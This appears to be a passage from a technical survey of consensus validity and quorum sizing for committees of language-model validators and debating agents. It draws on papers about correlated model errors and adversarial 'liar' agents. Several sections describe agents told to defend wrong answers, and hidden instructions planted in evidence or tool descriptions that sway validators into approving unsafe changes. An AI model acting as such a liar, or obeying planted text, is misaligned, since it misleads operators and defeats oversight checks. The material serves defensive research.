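Limiting the number of converts doesn't guarantee a true answer, because honest agents may be wrong from the start, as two were in the seven-agent example. Agreement alone doesn't rule out a false answer, so any protection has to come from validity, and most versions of validity don't depend on whether the answer is true.

### Three versions of validity

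Strong validity constrains the group only if all honest nodes start with the same value. Correct-proposal validity also applies when they start with different values, and requires the group to decide a value that at least one honest node proposed. External validity instead relies on an outside test. Under the definition in *Quick Order Fairness* (2021), a value that passes the test may come from a dishonest node.

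Suppose again that five agents are honest, two are liars, and A is correct. Suppose also that we have an ideal test, which only the correct answer passes:

| Honest agents start with | Liars propose | Decisions under strong validity | Decisions under correct-proposal validity | Decisions under the ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (all five) | B | A | A | A |
| A (three), B (two) | C | Any | A or B | A |
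| B (all five) | A | B | B | A |

In the last row, strong validity and the test contradict each other, so no protocol can satisfy both. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) therefore calls the two conditions incomparable.

The formal definition shows why only the test concerns truth. *On the Validity of Consensus* defines a version of validity as a function from the list of honest nodes and their proposals to the set of decisions the group may make. The input doesn't include whether a proposal is true, so if all honest nodes propose B, the group may make the same decisions whether B is true or false. External validity does not fit this definition, as Civit and colleagues note.

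The unanimity condition doesn't require the agreed value to be true, which was reasonable in its original application. According to *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, the condition was motivated by a spaceship cockpit with four sensors, one of which might be broken. Working sensors measure the same quantity, so a value they all report is probably close to the truth. But agents that share a misconception can unanimously report a false answer.

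Correct-proposal validity at least excludes answers that only liars hold. If two of seven agents are liars, any answer that three agents hold has an honest supporter. With three options, some option always gets at least three votes. With four, the votes may split 2, 2, 2 and 1, and then no particular answer is guaranteed to have an honest supporter. This makes the condition hard to satisfy for open-ended questions, where every agent may give a different answer.

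The names of these conditions vary between papers. *On the Validity of Consensus* uses "strong validity" for the condition that *Make Every Word Count* (2022) calls "strong unanimity" and *Probabilistic Indistinguishability* calls "weak validity". *Byzantine-Tolerant Consensus in GPU-Inspired Shared Memory* (2025) instead uses "strong validity" for the correct-proposal condition. A claim that a protocol for agents satisfies strong validity is therefore ambiguous unless it defines the term.

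### Replacing the test with a vote

External validity works well when a short program can run the test, but many questions given to language models have no such program. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu give the example of a request to let a service account change a production system that it could previously only read. The request may be well formed and properly signed and still break the isolation between two parts of the system. Whether it does depends on context that is hard to write into a fixed rule.

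He and Yu consider operators who use language-model agents, called validators, in place of the test. Each validator receives the same request, system snapshot, policy and evidence, and returns a signed vote to endorse, reject or abstain. If q validators endorse the request, their votes form a certificate and the change goes ahead. Unlike agents in a debate, the validators judge one fixed candidate and don't read each other's votes.

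The Honest Quorum Problem arises when q honest validators endorse an invalid change. None of them has lied, voted twice or missed a deadline, so every protocol check passes. The only faults are epistemic faults, which are wrong judgments by agents that follow the rules.

These faults do different damage depending on whether the candidate is false or true, so He and Yu set a separate bound for each case:

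- e limits how many honest validators endorse any one false candidate.
- u limits how many honest validators fail to give a usable vote for a true candidate.

Liars count toward f, not toward e or u. Unusable votes include rejections, abstentions, late replies and votes that the software fails to match. For example, two models may write the same access rule with its fields in a different order. If the software compares the raw text, it will count these as votes for two different rules.

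Both bounds hold only with a chosen probability. At the 5% level, e is the smallest number such that more than e honest validators endorse a false candidate at most 5% of the time. The value of e depends heavily on whether validators err on the same cases. Suppose each of nine honest validators endorses 20% of false candidates. If their errors are independent, more than four of them endorse the same false candidate only 2% of the time, so e = 4. If they all err on the same cases, all nine endorse a false candidate 20% of the time, so e = 9.

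### Why counting votes cannot establish truth

It would be convenient to have a voting rule that works without any bound on honest errors. He and Yu prove that none exists, and the argument is short:

1. Take any rule that turns a set of votes into a decision. It must accept at least one set of votes, since otherwise it could never approve anything.
2. Suppose the candidate is true and the validators cast exactly those votes. The rule accepts the candidate.
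3. Now suppose the candidate is false, but the validators misjudge it and cast the same votes, with the same names and signatures.
4. The rule has only the votes to go on, and they haven't changed, so it accepts the false candidate too.

The argument covers rules that require unanimity and rules that give some validators more weight. It resembles the argument about three generals, but the problem remains however many validators are added, while a fourth general was enough to solve the earlier one. The argument needs no traitor, since all the validators in the third step may be honest.

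The third step is possible only because nothing limits the honest validators' errors. He and Yu conclude that guaranteeing truth requires something outside the vote, such as a program that decides whether a candidate is valid, a trusted verifier, independently justified evidence, or a bound on false endorsements.

The theorem still allows votes to be useful evidence. If validators are usually right and err independently, five endorsements out of seven are a strong sign that a candidate is valid. But the vote itself cannot show that either condition holds.

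Adding copies of the same model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a flaw makes all the copies endorse the same false candidate in 2% of cases, and their votes are enough for a certificate. He and Yu show that the group then certifies a false candidate at least 2% of the time, however many copies the operator adds.

### Three conditions on the quorum

Once we have values for f, e and u, we can work out which quorum sizes q are safe.

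A false candidate can collect at most f votes from liars and e from honest validators. To keep it from getting a certificate, we need

q > f + e.

Two conflicting candidates must not both get certificates. As in the classical case, any two quorums must therefore share an honest validator. They overlap in at least 2q − n validators, so we need

2q − n > f.

Finally, a true candidate must be able to get a certificate even if all liars withhold their votes. Of the n − f honest validators, up to u may fail to give a usable vote, so we need

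q ≤ n − f − u.

The bound e doesn't appear in the second condition because a mistaken validator still follows the rule against voting for two conflicting candidates. If e and u are both zero and n = 3f + 1, the only solution is the classical quorum, q = 2f + 1.

Take ten validators, of which one may be a liar, and suppose u = 2. The second condition requires 2q > 11, so q must be at least 6. The third requires q to be at most 10 − 1 − 2 = 7. Whether 6 and 7 are both safe depends on e:

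| e | Most votes a false candidate can get | Smallest q that stops it | Quorums that meet all three conditions | Validators needed under the cruder rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 or 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 or 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 or 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | None | 22 |

With e = 4, a false candidate gets at most five votes, so a quorum of 6 or 7 works. The first four false endorsements don't raise the required quorum in this example, because the group already needs 6 to prevent conflicting certificates. With e = 6, a false candidate can get seven votes, so the quorum would have to be at least 8. But a true candidate is certain of only seven votes, so no quorum works.

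The last column shows the result of treating every mistaken validator as a liar. The classical bound becomes n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, which requires 16 validators when e = 4. He and Yu mention this rule as a safe but deliberately pessimistic alternative. It requires more validators than necessary because it allows for mistaken ones voting for two conflicting candidates, which they never do. It also leaves out u, so it doesn't ensure that true candidates are certified.

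In the row for e = 5, a quorum of 7 works even though five of the nine honest validators, a majority, can endorse a false candidate, because at least seven of the nine endorse any true one. The quorum depends on this difference in how validators treat true and false candidates. In general, a workable quorum requires n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u, so a committee that recognises true candidates reliably can tolerate more false endorsements.

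### When the answers compete for votes

This tolerance shrinks in a debate, where agents choose between rival answers. An honest agent that votes for the false answer B can't also vote for the true answer A, so it counts toward both e and u. If c honest agents vote for B and the others vote for A, then e = u = c, and the conditions reduce to

n > 3f + 2c.

He and Yu derive this as a special case. Each liar and each honest agent that votes for B raises the required group size by the same amount as in the earlier formula for nodes that average numbers. A group of ten with one liar can therefore tolerate three honest agents that vote for B, with a quorum of 6. The earlier estimate of three converts came from a theorem about averaging, and here it follows from counting votes.

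The group of seven with two liars and two mistaken agents does not meet this condition. With a quorum of 5, neither B's four votes nor A's three are enough, so the group reaches no decision. It would need 11 agents and a quorum of 7 to be sure of certifying A.

If a trusted coordinator publishes every vote, liars can't vote for both answers either. Two certificates can then conflict only if they share no voters, so the second condition weakens to 2q > n. Nine agents are enough, with a quorum of 5. This agrees with the earlier requirement that wrong agents of all kinds make up less than half the group.

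These results treat persuasion and honest error alike, since the quorum depends only on the agents' final votes. But the results take c as given. If liars' arguments can raise c during the discussion, the operator needs a bound on c that still holds afterward.

### Estimating e and u

The conditions are only as reliable as the values used for e and u. He and Yu propose to estimate both on labelled tasks, where the operator already knows the right verdict. After the committee votes on each task, the operator counts the honest endorsements of each false candidate and the unusable votes on each true one. The operator then takes a high percentile of each count, adds a margin for sampling error, and uses the results to choose q.

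He and Yu illustrate the calculation with figures they describe as synthetic, for two committees of seven, each with f = 1. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. A safe quorum would then need all seven votes, but a true candidate is guaranteed only four. For a committee drawn from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. The example shows how diversity would help if it lowered e and u, but it is not evidence that diversity does lower them.

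Rare failures are hard to bound this way. Suppose the operator tests 500 false candidates and honest endorsements never exceed the proposed e. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that they exceed e in less than about 0.6% of such cases. To support a claim of one in a million, the operator would need about three million cases in which they never exceed e. He and Yu also warn that a few hundred examples can't support such a claim.

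Knowing the correlation between each pair of validators is not enough either. Suppose three validators each endorse half of all false candidates, and any two endorse the same one no more often than chance predicts. If all three are independent, they all endorse the same false candidate one time in eight. Suppose instead that either exactly one validator endorses a candidate or all three do, with the four possible combinations equally likely. Every pair still looks independent, but all three endorse the same false candidate one time in four. The operator has to measure how often many validators fail together, which takes more data than measuring pairs.

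The labels are easiest to get when a program can check the answer, but then the operator could run the program instead of holding a vote. Validators are most useful for questions that no program can settle, and labels for those have to come from audits, simulations or expert judgment. Estimation can still make sense in such cases, since experts might spend a week on each of several hundred test cases but could not do so for every request. Any errors the experts make will carry over into the estimate.

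### When the adversary chooses the evidence

An error rate estimated from past cases is of little use for predicting errors on cases that an adversary selects. Suppose a committee certifies one in a thousand false changes, because some rare kind of evidence misleads most of its members. An attacker who has studied the validators can submit that kind of evidence every time. An attacker who knows nothing about them can keep trying, and the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

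Isolating the validators stops them from persuading one another, but they all read the same evidence, so its author can try to persuade all of them at once. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) list this among the possible attacks on their own validator system. An attacker hides instructions for the validators in the proposed change or its evidence. Their defence prevents one compromised validator from reaching the approval threshold alone, but it doesn't help much if the same text sways several.

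In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu acknowledge that an adversary who picks tasks after studying the validators can invalidate an average-case estimate. They suggest repairing the theory either by requiring e to hold for every case the adversary could construct, not just for a typical workload, or by counting the validators the adversary can influence as part of f.

If influenced validators count toward f, the group of ten with u = 2 can't tolerate even one, because raising f from 1 to 2 leaves no workable quorum. The same group could tolerate up to five if they counted toward e. An influenced validator still votes only once, so it fits more naturally in e.

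A worst-case value of e is the right requirement, but testing can't establish it. Adversarial tests show how many validators are swayed by the attacks tried, and a better attack may sway more. If some text could persuade all nine honest validators in the group of ten, e would be 9, and a safe quorum would need more than the group's ten votes. A useful worst-case bound must therefore come from something that limits the effect of the text, such as a check outside the model.

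He and Yu also recommend that an estimate expire, typically after 30 days, and that the operator withdraw it at once if a model, tool or source of evidence changes. They recommend sending requests that differ from the tested kind to a human or another fallback, and including poisoned evidence and hidden instructions in the tests. These measures make an attack harder and keep operators from relying on an outdated estimate. The estimate is still an average rather than a worst case, because an attacker can also look for misleading evidence within the tested kind of request.

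Debate makes the problem worse. The model adds f and e as separate quantities, which is reasonable while validators vote in isolation. Once they read each other's arguments, every liar contributes to the evidence, so e depends on what the f liars write. An operator who lets validators debate therefore can't rely on a value of e measured while they were isolated.

### What the experiments measured

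The experiment in He and Yu's *Semantic Quorum Assurance* comes closest to a measurement. They wrote 500 scenarios from templates, covering changes to cloud systems, databases and access rights. They used 100 to calibrate the system and tested it on 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes, running each five times. They left ambiguous scenarios out of the main results.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
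|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Quorum of validators running one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Quorum of validators running different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

In these scenarios, the diverse quorum approved only about 2 of 600 unsafe trials. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the single-model quorum ran only a compact model, while the diverse quorum could also use two frontier models.

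The figures don't give e or u either, because they describe the decisions of whole quorums, not how many validators erred on each case. The system also weights each approval by the validator's estimated reliability and lets some specialised validators veto a change, rather than simply counting votes.

We can still draw a rough conclusion about the first condition, which requires that false endorsements stay below the quorum. In the single-model group, false endorsements were enough for approval in 21% of unsafe trials, so the condition clearly failed at the 5% level. The diverse quorum approved 0.3% of unsafe changes with vetoes and 3.7% when He and Yu switched them off. Most of its improvement over the single-model group therefore didn't depend on vetoes, but the last few percentage points did. The scenarios came from templates, not from an attacker who had studied the committee, so we can't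 infer how the validators would fare against evidence written to deceive them.

He and Yu (2026) later reported much more dramatic figures in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, but they simulated the reviewers instead of using language models. Each committee had three reviewers and decided by majority. When all three relied on the same corrupted source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions, compared with 6.7% when each had a separate source and only one was corrupted. The simulated reviewers failed at random with probabilities that He and Yu had set in advance, so the results confirm the arithmetic of shared sources but don't measure how often real models are misled by bad evidence.

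The same paper specifies a benchmark of 120 tasks for testing real models. In one task, the reviewers must decide whether to delete a copy of a database. Three queries are still running on it, but a faulty monitoring report shows none, while two other sources correctly show activity. He and Yu published the tasks without results from any model, and they describe how real models would behave on them as an open empirical question. The protocol keeps reviewers from seeing each other's evidence or talking to each other, so even a full set of results would not show how many reviewers a liar could persuade to delete the database.

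## Why similar models fail together

The group's fault-tolerance guarantee depends on how many agents give in to a hostile argument during the same discussion. An operator can easily test how often a single agent gives in, but that rate does not determine how many will give in together. If agents share weights, training data, prompts or sources, an argument that persuades one of them is likely to persuade the others too.

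### From one agent's rate to the group's risk

The earlier group of ten, with one liar and nine honest agents, can tolerate two converts. Suppose tests on single agents show that each gives in to 10% of hostile arguments. If the nine convert independently of one another, three or more convert in about 5% of discussions. If they are copies that always react alike, all nine convert in 10% of discussions and none in the rest, so the risk to the group is about twice as high even though each agent is no easier to persuade.

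The gap widens as the group grows. A group of 3f + 1 agents with one liar fails once a third of its honest agents convert. Adding independent agents soon makes this very unlikely, because the share that converts settles near 10%, but adding any number of identical copies leaves the risk at 10%.

A group can fail more often than it would if all its agents reacted identically. Suppose one hostile argument in five has a one-half chance of converting each agent, while the other four convert nobody. An agent tested alone still gives in 10% of the time. But the effective argument converts about half the group, well over a third, so a group of ten fails in 18% of discussions. Adding agents makes this slightly worse, because in a larger group the share converted is more likely to be close to half.

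If nine agents each have a measured conversion rate of 10%, the chance that three or more convert in the same discussion can be anywhere from 0 to 30%. It is 0 if the agents all fall for different arguments, because then three never convert at once. It can't exceed 30% because the agents average 0.9 converts per discussion, and the average would be higher if three or more converted in over 30% of discussions.

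| How the agents' conversions are related | Risk with 10 agents | Risk with 31 agents | Risk with 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.05% | Practically 0 |
| All convert or none do | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One argument in five converts each agent with probability one half | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Worst case | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Using copies of one model also helps an attacker who can run that model privately, because they can try arguments on it and send only one that worked.

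### Independently written programs

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result, on the assumption that different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) challenged this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, where separately written versions failed on the same inputs. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu) cites the experiment as the reason to measure diversity instead of assuming it.

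Programs written by separate teams can fail together even if the teams don't copy from one another. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu trace these coincident errors to shared specifications and difficult inputs. Difficult inputs alone are enough to cause them. Suppose two programs never fail on 90% of inputs, and each fails on half of the remaining 10%, independently of the other. Each program then fails on 5% of all inputs. If failures were independent overall, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs, but both fail on 2.5%, ten times as many.

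The same reasoning applies to persuasion. Some false arguments are harder to see through than others, whoever reads them, so even unrelated models would probably not be persuaded independently of one another. Shared weights and training data add to this dependence.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Most of the available measurements are of errors that models make without any discussion. They show how far the models are from independent, but not how often models are persuaded together.

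Repeated answers from one model vary less than one might expect. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, sampled five open models 25 times per question at each of two randomness settings. Raising the randomness changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a small audit that took three more samples after each error. All three repeated the original mistake for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet. Longer reasoning may not help either, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that models' errors become more concentrated when they reason before answering.

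A simple formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k voters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent voters. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 no number of voters is worth more than two independent ones.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this measure to rough estimates of quantities. Thirty answers from a typical model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.3 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged 1,000 items were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

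If the nine honest agents in the group of ten were as correlated as those judges, they too would be equivalent to about two independent agents. This number is only a guide to the group's risk, because it measures how reliable an average is, not how often a third of the agents fail at once.

Whether mistaken models choose the same wrong answer also matters for a fault budget, since scattered errors can't form a quorum. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain in accuracy from a pooled vote of five models. When several of their models erred on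 a question from the MATH benchmark, those models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

Training on similar text is an obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations of up to 0.35. Even models that share no misconception might therefore tend to choose the same answer when they are unsure.

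Many of these models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily more independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that found errors became more correlated as models became more capable.

Some evidence also favours voting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from twelve solutions written by one model. On one benchmark, this picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for a vote among the model's own solutions. The gains were especially large on AIME competition problems, where agreement did as well as a perfect selector could have.

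These findings are compatible, because wrong answers to hard mathematics problems are more varied. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer made up 65–87% of a model's wrong responses on MATH, but only 20–63% on AIME problems. When wrong answers vary, agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct. A liar in a debate can undo this by promoting one wrong answer, since agents that would have made different errors may then settle on it.

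### How much different families help

Whether a shared developer makes models' errors more alike seems to depend on the task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference in error similarity between same-family pairs and other pairs. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found a difference when they gave twelve models 8,366 yes-or-no questions based on medical exams.

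Turkmen and colleagues represent each model's performance on a question as a hidden score, made up of a part common to all models and a part specific to that model. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. The correlation ρ between two models' scores was about 0.7–0.8 within a family and 0.4–0.5 across families. The gap was smaller on general-knowledge questions, where ρ was about 0.8 between OpenAI's models and 0.6–0.7 across families. The correlation between models' errors is lower than the correlation between their scores.

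In a very large committee the models' own parts cancel out, but the common part remains. If each model errs with probability ε and all pairs have the same ρ, even the best possible way of combining their answers leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, this floor is about 17% at ρ = 0.75 and 10% at ρ = 0.45. Mixing families lowers the floor considerably but doesn't remove it.

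The same model can be applied to persuasion if we assume that conversions are as correlated as these errors. Suppose each honest agent converts with probability 0.1, and a very large group with one liar fails when more than a third of the honest agents convert. The probability of failure is then about 11% at ρ = 0.75 and 8% at ρ = 0.45, but almost zero if the agents are independent. On this estimate, mixing model families reduces the risk much less than independence would.

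Voting has also produced only modest measured benefits. In the medical test, the best single model got about 16.9% of questions wrong, and the best committee, made up of five models from four families, got 16.3% wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, which come from different developers. Combining them raised accuracy on MATH by 1.6 percentage points, but would have raised it by 5 if their failures had been independent.

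Mixing models from different developers can still produce the right answer to individual questions that similar models get wrong. Turkmen and colleagues asked models whether transport along a nerve fibre runs in both directions, which it does. A group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% mostly said no, while a group from four developers, averaging only 72%, said yes by three votes to one.

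### Different models with the same source

Models from different families can also fail together because they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu) proposes counting the possible causes of failure instead of the reviewers. Its measure, the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three rely on the same monitoring feed, the cut is 1, because an error in that feed could mislead all three.

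Adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can't increase the number of faults needed to compromise a vote. If three approvals are required, any set of faults that could compromise three reviewers before can still do so. To make the vote harder to compromise, an operator has to separate the sources the reviewers depend on or change the voting rule.

The cut also depends on which faults the operator has thought of. If two reviewers query different services that read from the same database, a single fault in that database reaches both reviewers, even though their sources seem separate. Discovering another shared source can lower the cut but cannot raise it.

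He and Yu's simulation of three reviewers and one corrupted source also varied the models and the voting rule:

| Models | Sources | Unsafe actions approved by majority | Unsafe actions approved unanimously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different | Separate | 6.7% | 0.1% |

This table shows only that model diversity doesn't help against a fault that misleads every kind of model equally. The simulation used no language models, and this comparison left out faults shared by models in the same family, so diversity had little chance to make a difference.

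A benchmark of 120 tasks by He and Yu could measure whether real models are misled equally, but they published it without results. It contains 80 unsafe and 40 safe proposals from five areas: deleting infrastructure, changing security rules, rolling back software, granting access and complying with written policies. Each task has three packages of evidence, and any accurate package is enough to decide correctly. In the unsafe tasks, one package is corrupted. The protocol assigns real models to the same four committees and runs each task five times per committee. Comparing the first two committees would show how much it helps to use different models when all of them read the corrupted package.

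A debate is like the committees with a shared source because every agent reads the liar's message, so the cut is 1 whichever models take part. But the cut counts only the agents that a fault can reach, and some of those agents may read a false argument without believing it. Mixing model families can therefore help if the models react differently to what they read.

### Mixed panels with a liar

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, using panels of three agents that debated for five rounds. Their largest effects came from Llama-3.1-70B agents on 262 hard problems from MATH. In some panels they replaced one Llama agent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was either honest or instructed to defend a plausible wrong answer without checking it.

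Their main measure is the harmful-revision rate, the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer. It includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The table gives this rate for the first round of discussion, along with the honest agents' accuracy at the end:

| Third agent, alongside two honest Llama agents | Honest agents' answers that changed | Changes that ended in a wrong answer | Harmful changes as a share of all answers | Final accuracy |
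|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Llama | 12% | 89% | 11% | 42% |
| Honest outsider | 42% | 35% | 15% | 71% |
| Lying outsider | 44% | 90% | 40% | 22% |

An honest outsider helped a great deal. It made the Llama agents change their answers more often, and most of the extra changes were corrections.

However, the harmful-revision rate misses most of the damage from a lying outsider. The rate is 90% with the liar and 89% in the all-Llama panel, so Nilayam and colleagues estimate the harm from a lying outsider at 0.9 percentage points and the benefit of an honest one at 53.9. By their formula, adding an outsider of unknown loyalty is worthwhile unless the probability that it is lying exceeds 98%. But the lying outsider caused more than three times as many harmful changes as the third Llama agent, and final accuracy fell by almost half. An honest outsider raises final accuracy by 29 points and a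 lying one lowers it by 20, so the break-even probability is 59%. Diversity is still worthwhile if the operator has reason to trust the outsider, but the case for it is much weaker than under the 98% threshold.

In another experiment, the liar was already on the panel and ran the same Llama model as the two honest agents. Nilayam and colleagues took the questions that all honest agents initially answered correctly and measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong. This flip rate was 14% without a liar and 31% with one. It fell to 6% when they kept the liar but replaced one of the honest Llama agents with an honest agent running a different model.

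Part of this improvement could arise because the outsider, which counts as one of the two honest agents, is harder to persuade. But that can't explain all of it. If at least one of two Llama agents flips on 31% of questions, their flip rates must average at least 15%. In the mixed panel, the remaining Llama agent flipped on at most 6%. The two panels' figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the outsider's presence made the Llama agent less likely to flip.

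It is less clear that the protection came from diversity. The outsider was also stronger than the Llama agents, and it may have helped mainly because it was better at mathematics. The experiment did not test this by including a panel with a stronger Llama model. With GPT-4.1 agents, the flip rate fell only from 9% to 5%, a drop small enough that the outsider's own resistance might account for it. Among very small models on easier arithmetic problems, an honest outsider lowered the harmful-revision rate only from 84% to 75%.

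The flip rate also doesn't show whether the Llama agents were persuaded together. If 31% is the share of questions on which at least one of the two flipped, each may have flipped on a different 15% or so, or both may have flipped on the same 31%. Adding more copies might make the group safer in the first case but would not in the second. Researchers would have to report how many honest agents flipped on each question to show which case is closer to the truth.

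## How often agents abandon correct answers under adversarial argument

A liar can make a group decide wrongly just by voting, without persuading anyone. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, calculate how much this lowers accuracy. If three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly, independently of one another, and decide by majority, the group is right 89.6% of the time. If one of the three always votes for a wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, which happens 64% of the time. Accuracy falls by 25.6 percentage points even though no agent has changed its answer. By the same calculation, one liar reduces accuracy by 12.3 points in a group of five and 6.6 points in a group of seven.

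A fall in group accuracy therefore reflects both the liars' own votes and the votes of honest agents they have persuaded. The correct-to-wrong rate excludes the liars' votes. It is the share of honest agents with an initially correct answer that hold a wrong one after discussion.

Many studies don't report this rate, but some report the honest agents' average accuracy before and after discussion, which gives a lower bound. If accuracy falls from p to q, the agents must have abandoned at least (p − q)/p of their initially correct answers. For example, a fall from 60% to 45% means they abandoned at least 25% of those answers. The true figure is higher if they also corrected some wrong answers during the discussion.

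### Changes that no liar caused

Agents also change their answers for no apparent reason. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents, none of them adversarial. They then asked the agents again on about 1,000 questions where the five had disagreed. Agents that saw no other answers still changed their own 37% of the time. By their counts, 452 of about 1,918 correct answers (24%) became wrong without any persuasion. Of the correct answers that agents kept in this condition, 20% changed to a peer's wrong answer when the agents saw the others' answers without their reasons.

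These rates are high because Hao and colleagues looked only at disputed questions. Over all 4,900 questions, the agents were right about 75% of the time. If we assume they would have kept their answers on questions where they already agreed, the same 452 losses are about 2.5% of all correct answers. A correct-to-wrong rate means little unless we know how sure the agents were at the start.

A test of persuasion therefore needs a matching run without a liar. Nilayam and colleagues included one in their three-agent debates. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which at least one honest agent gave up a correct answer. With GPT-4.1 agents on hard mathematics problems, it was 8.7% without a liar and 9.1% with one. The liar talked agents into wrong answers in some debates, but in others it kept them from needlessly changing a correct answer to a wrong one. On science problems, the flip rate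 rose from 0.4% without a liar to 7.3% with one. The comparison somewhat understates the liar's effect, because the panels without a liar had three honest agents who could go wrong, and the others had only two.

A low correct-to-wrong rate isn't enough to make an agent useful in a debate, because an agent that never changes its answer has a rate of zero but can't be corrected when it is wrong. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) therefore proposes training models both to resist false arguments and to accept valid corrections.

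### Three liars out of five

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, report both the group's errors and the honest agents' conversions. Their benchmark has 356 tasks: 100 factual questions with documents to search, 100 questions that take several steps of reasoning, 56 office, travel and banking tasks, and 100 harmful requests. They combined these with six families of attack to make 3,958 test cases. Four families plant text in the task, files, searchable documents or tool descriptions. Another compromises the orchestrator, the model that coordinates the group, and the last makes some agents lie.

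The tests with liars used five agents running GPT-4o. Each agent answered 100 questions on its own, read the other agents' reports once, and then revised its answer. The orchestrator, also GPT-4o, read the final reports and wrote the group's answer. Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of liar. Colluding liars all promoted the same wrong answer, independent ones each chose their own, and inconsistent ones told different agents different things.

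| Kind of liar | Liars among five agents | Correct group answers that became wrong | Correct honest agents that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 1 | 14.81% | 2.14% |
| Colluding | 2 | 16.98% | 0.75% |
| Colluding | 3 | 28.30% | 3.26% |
| Independent | 1 | 7.55% | 1.60% |
| Independent | 2 | 11.32% | 1.42% |
| Independent | 3 | 11.32% | 0.00% |
| Inconsistent | 3 | 5.66% | 1.06% |

The third column covers only questions that the group answered correctly without an attack. Some of those answers would have changed by chance, but probably few, since only 2–4% became wrong when the three compromised agents pursued other goals, such as running up costs.

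With three colluding liars, the group lost 15 of 53 answers and 3 of 92 honest agents were converted, so at most three of the 15 lost questions can involve a conversion. On the other 12 or more, the group went wrong because of the liars' reports, any mistakes the honest agents had made from the start, and how the orchestrator weighed them.

The orchestrator also prevented most of the possible damage. Three liars who agree win every majority vote among five agents, so a majority vote would have gotten all 53 questions wrong. The orchestrator got 38 right because it judged the reports instead of counting them. Its judgment looks less impressive against a single liar. Four honest agents outvote one liar whenever at least three of them are right, yet the group still got about 8 of 54 questions wrong. A majority vote might have missed some of these too, if the honest agents were already divided.

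The orchestrator treated the same kind of evidence differently in two runs of one question, which asked which film ranks first at the worldwide box office. The correct answer was *Avatar*. In the first run, three colluding liars named *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents started with *Avatar*, but after reading the liars' reports, one called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator chose *Endgame* and cited the majority. In the second run, three independent liars all ended up naming *Titanic*, while the honest agents kept *Avatar*. The orchestrator overruled the majority because the honest agents had better evidence.

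The honest agents in the first run never adopted the liars' answer, but they stopped supporting the correct one. Liu and colleagues don't mention withdrawn answers when they define the correct-to-wrong rate, so the 3.26% figure may understate the liars' influence. In He and Yu's quorum conditions, an agent that withdraws its answer counts toward u, the number of honest agents that fail to support a true answer, but not toward e, the number that endorse a false one.

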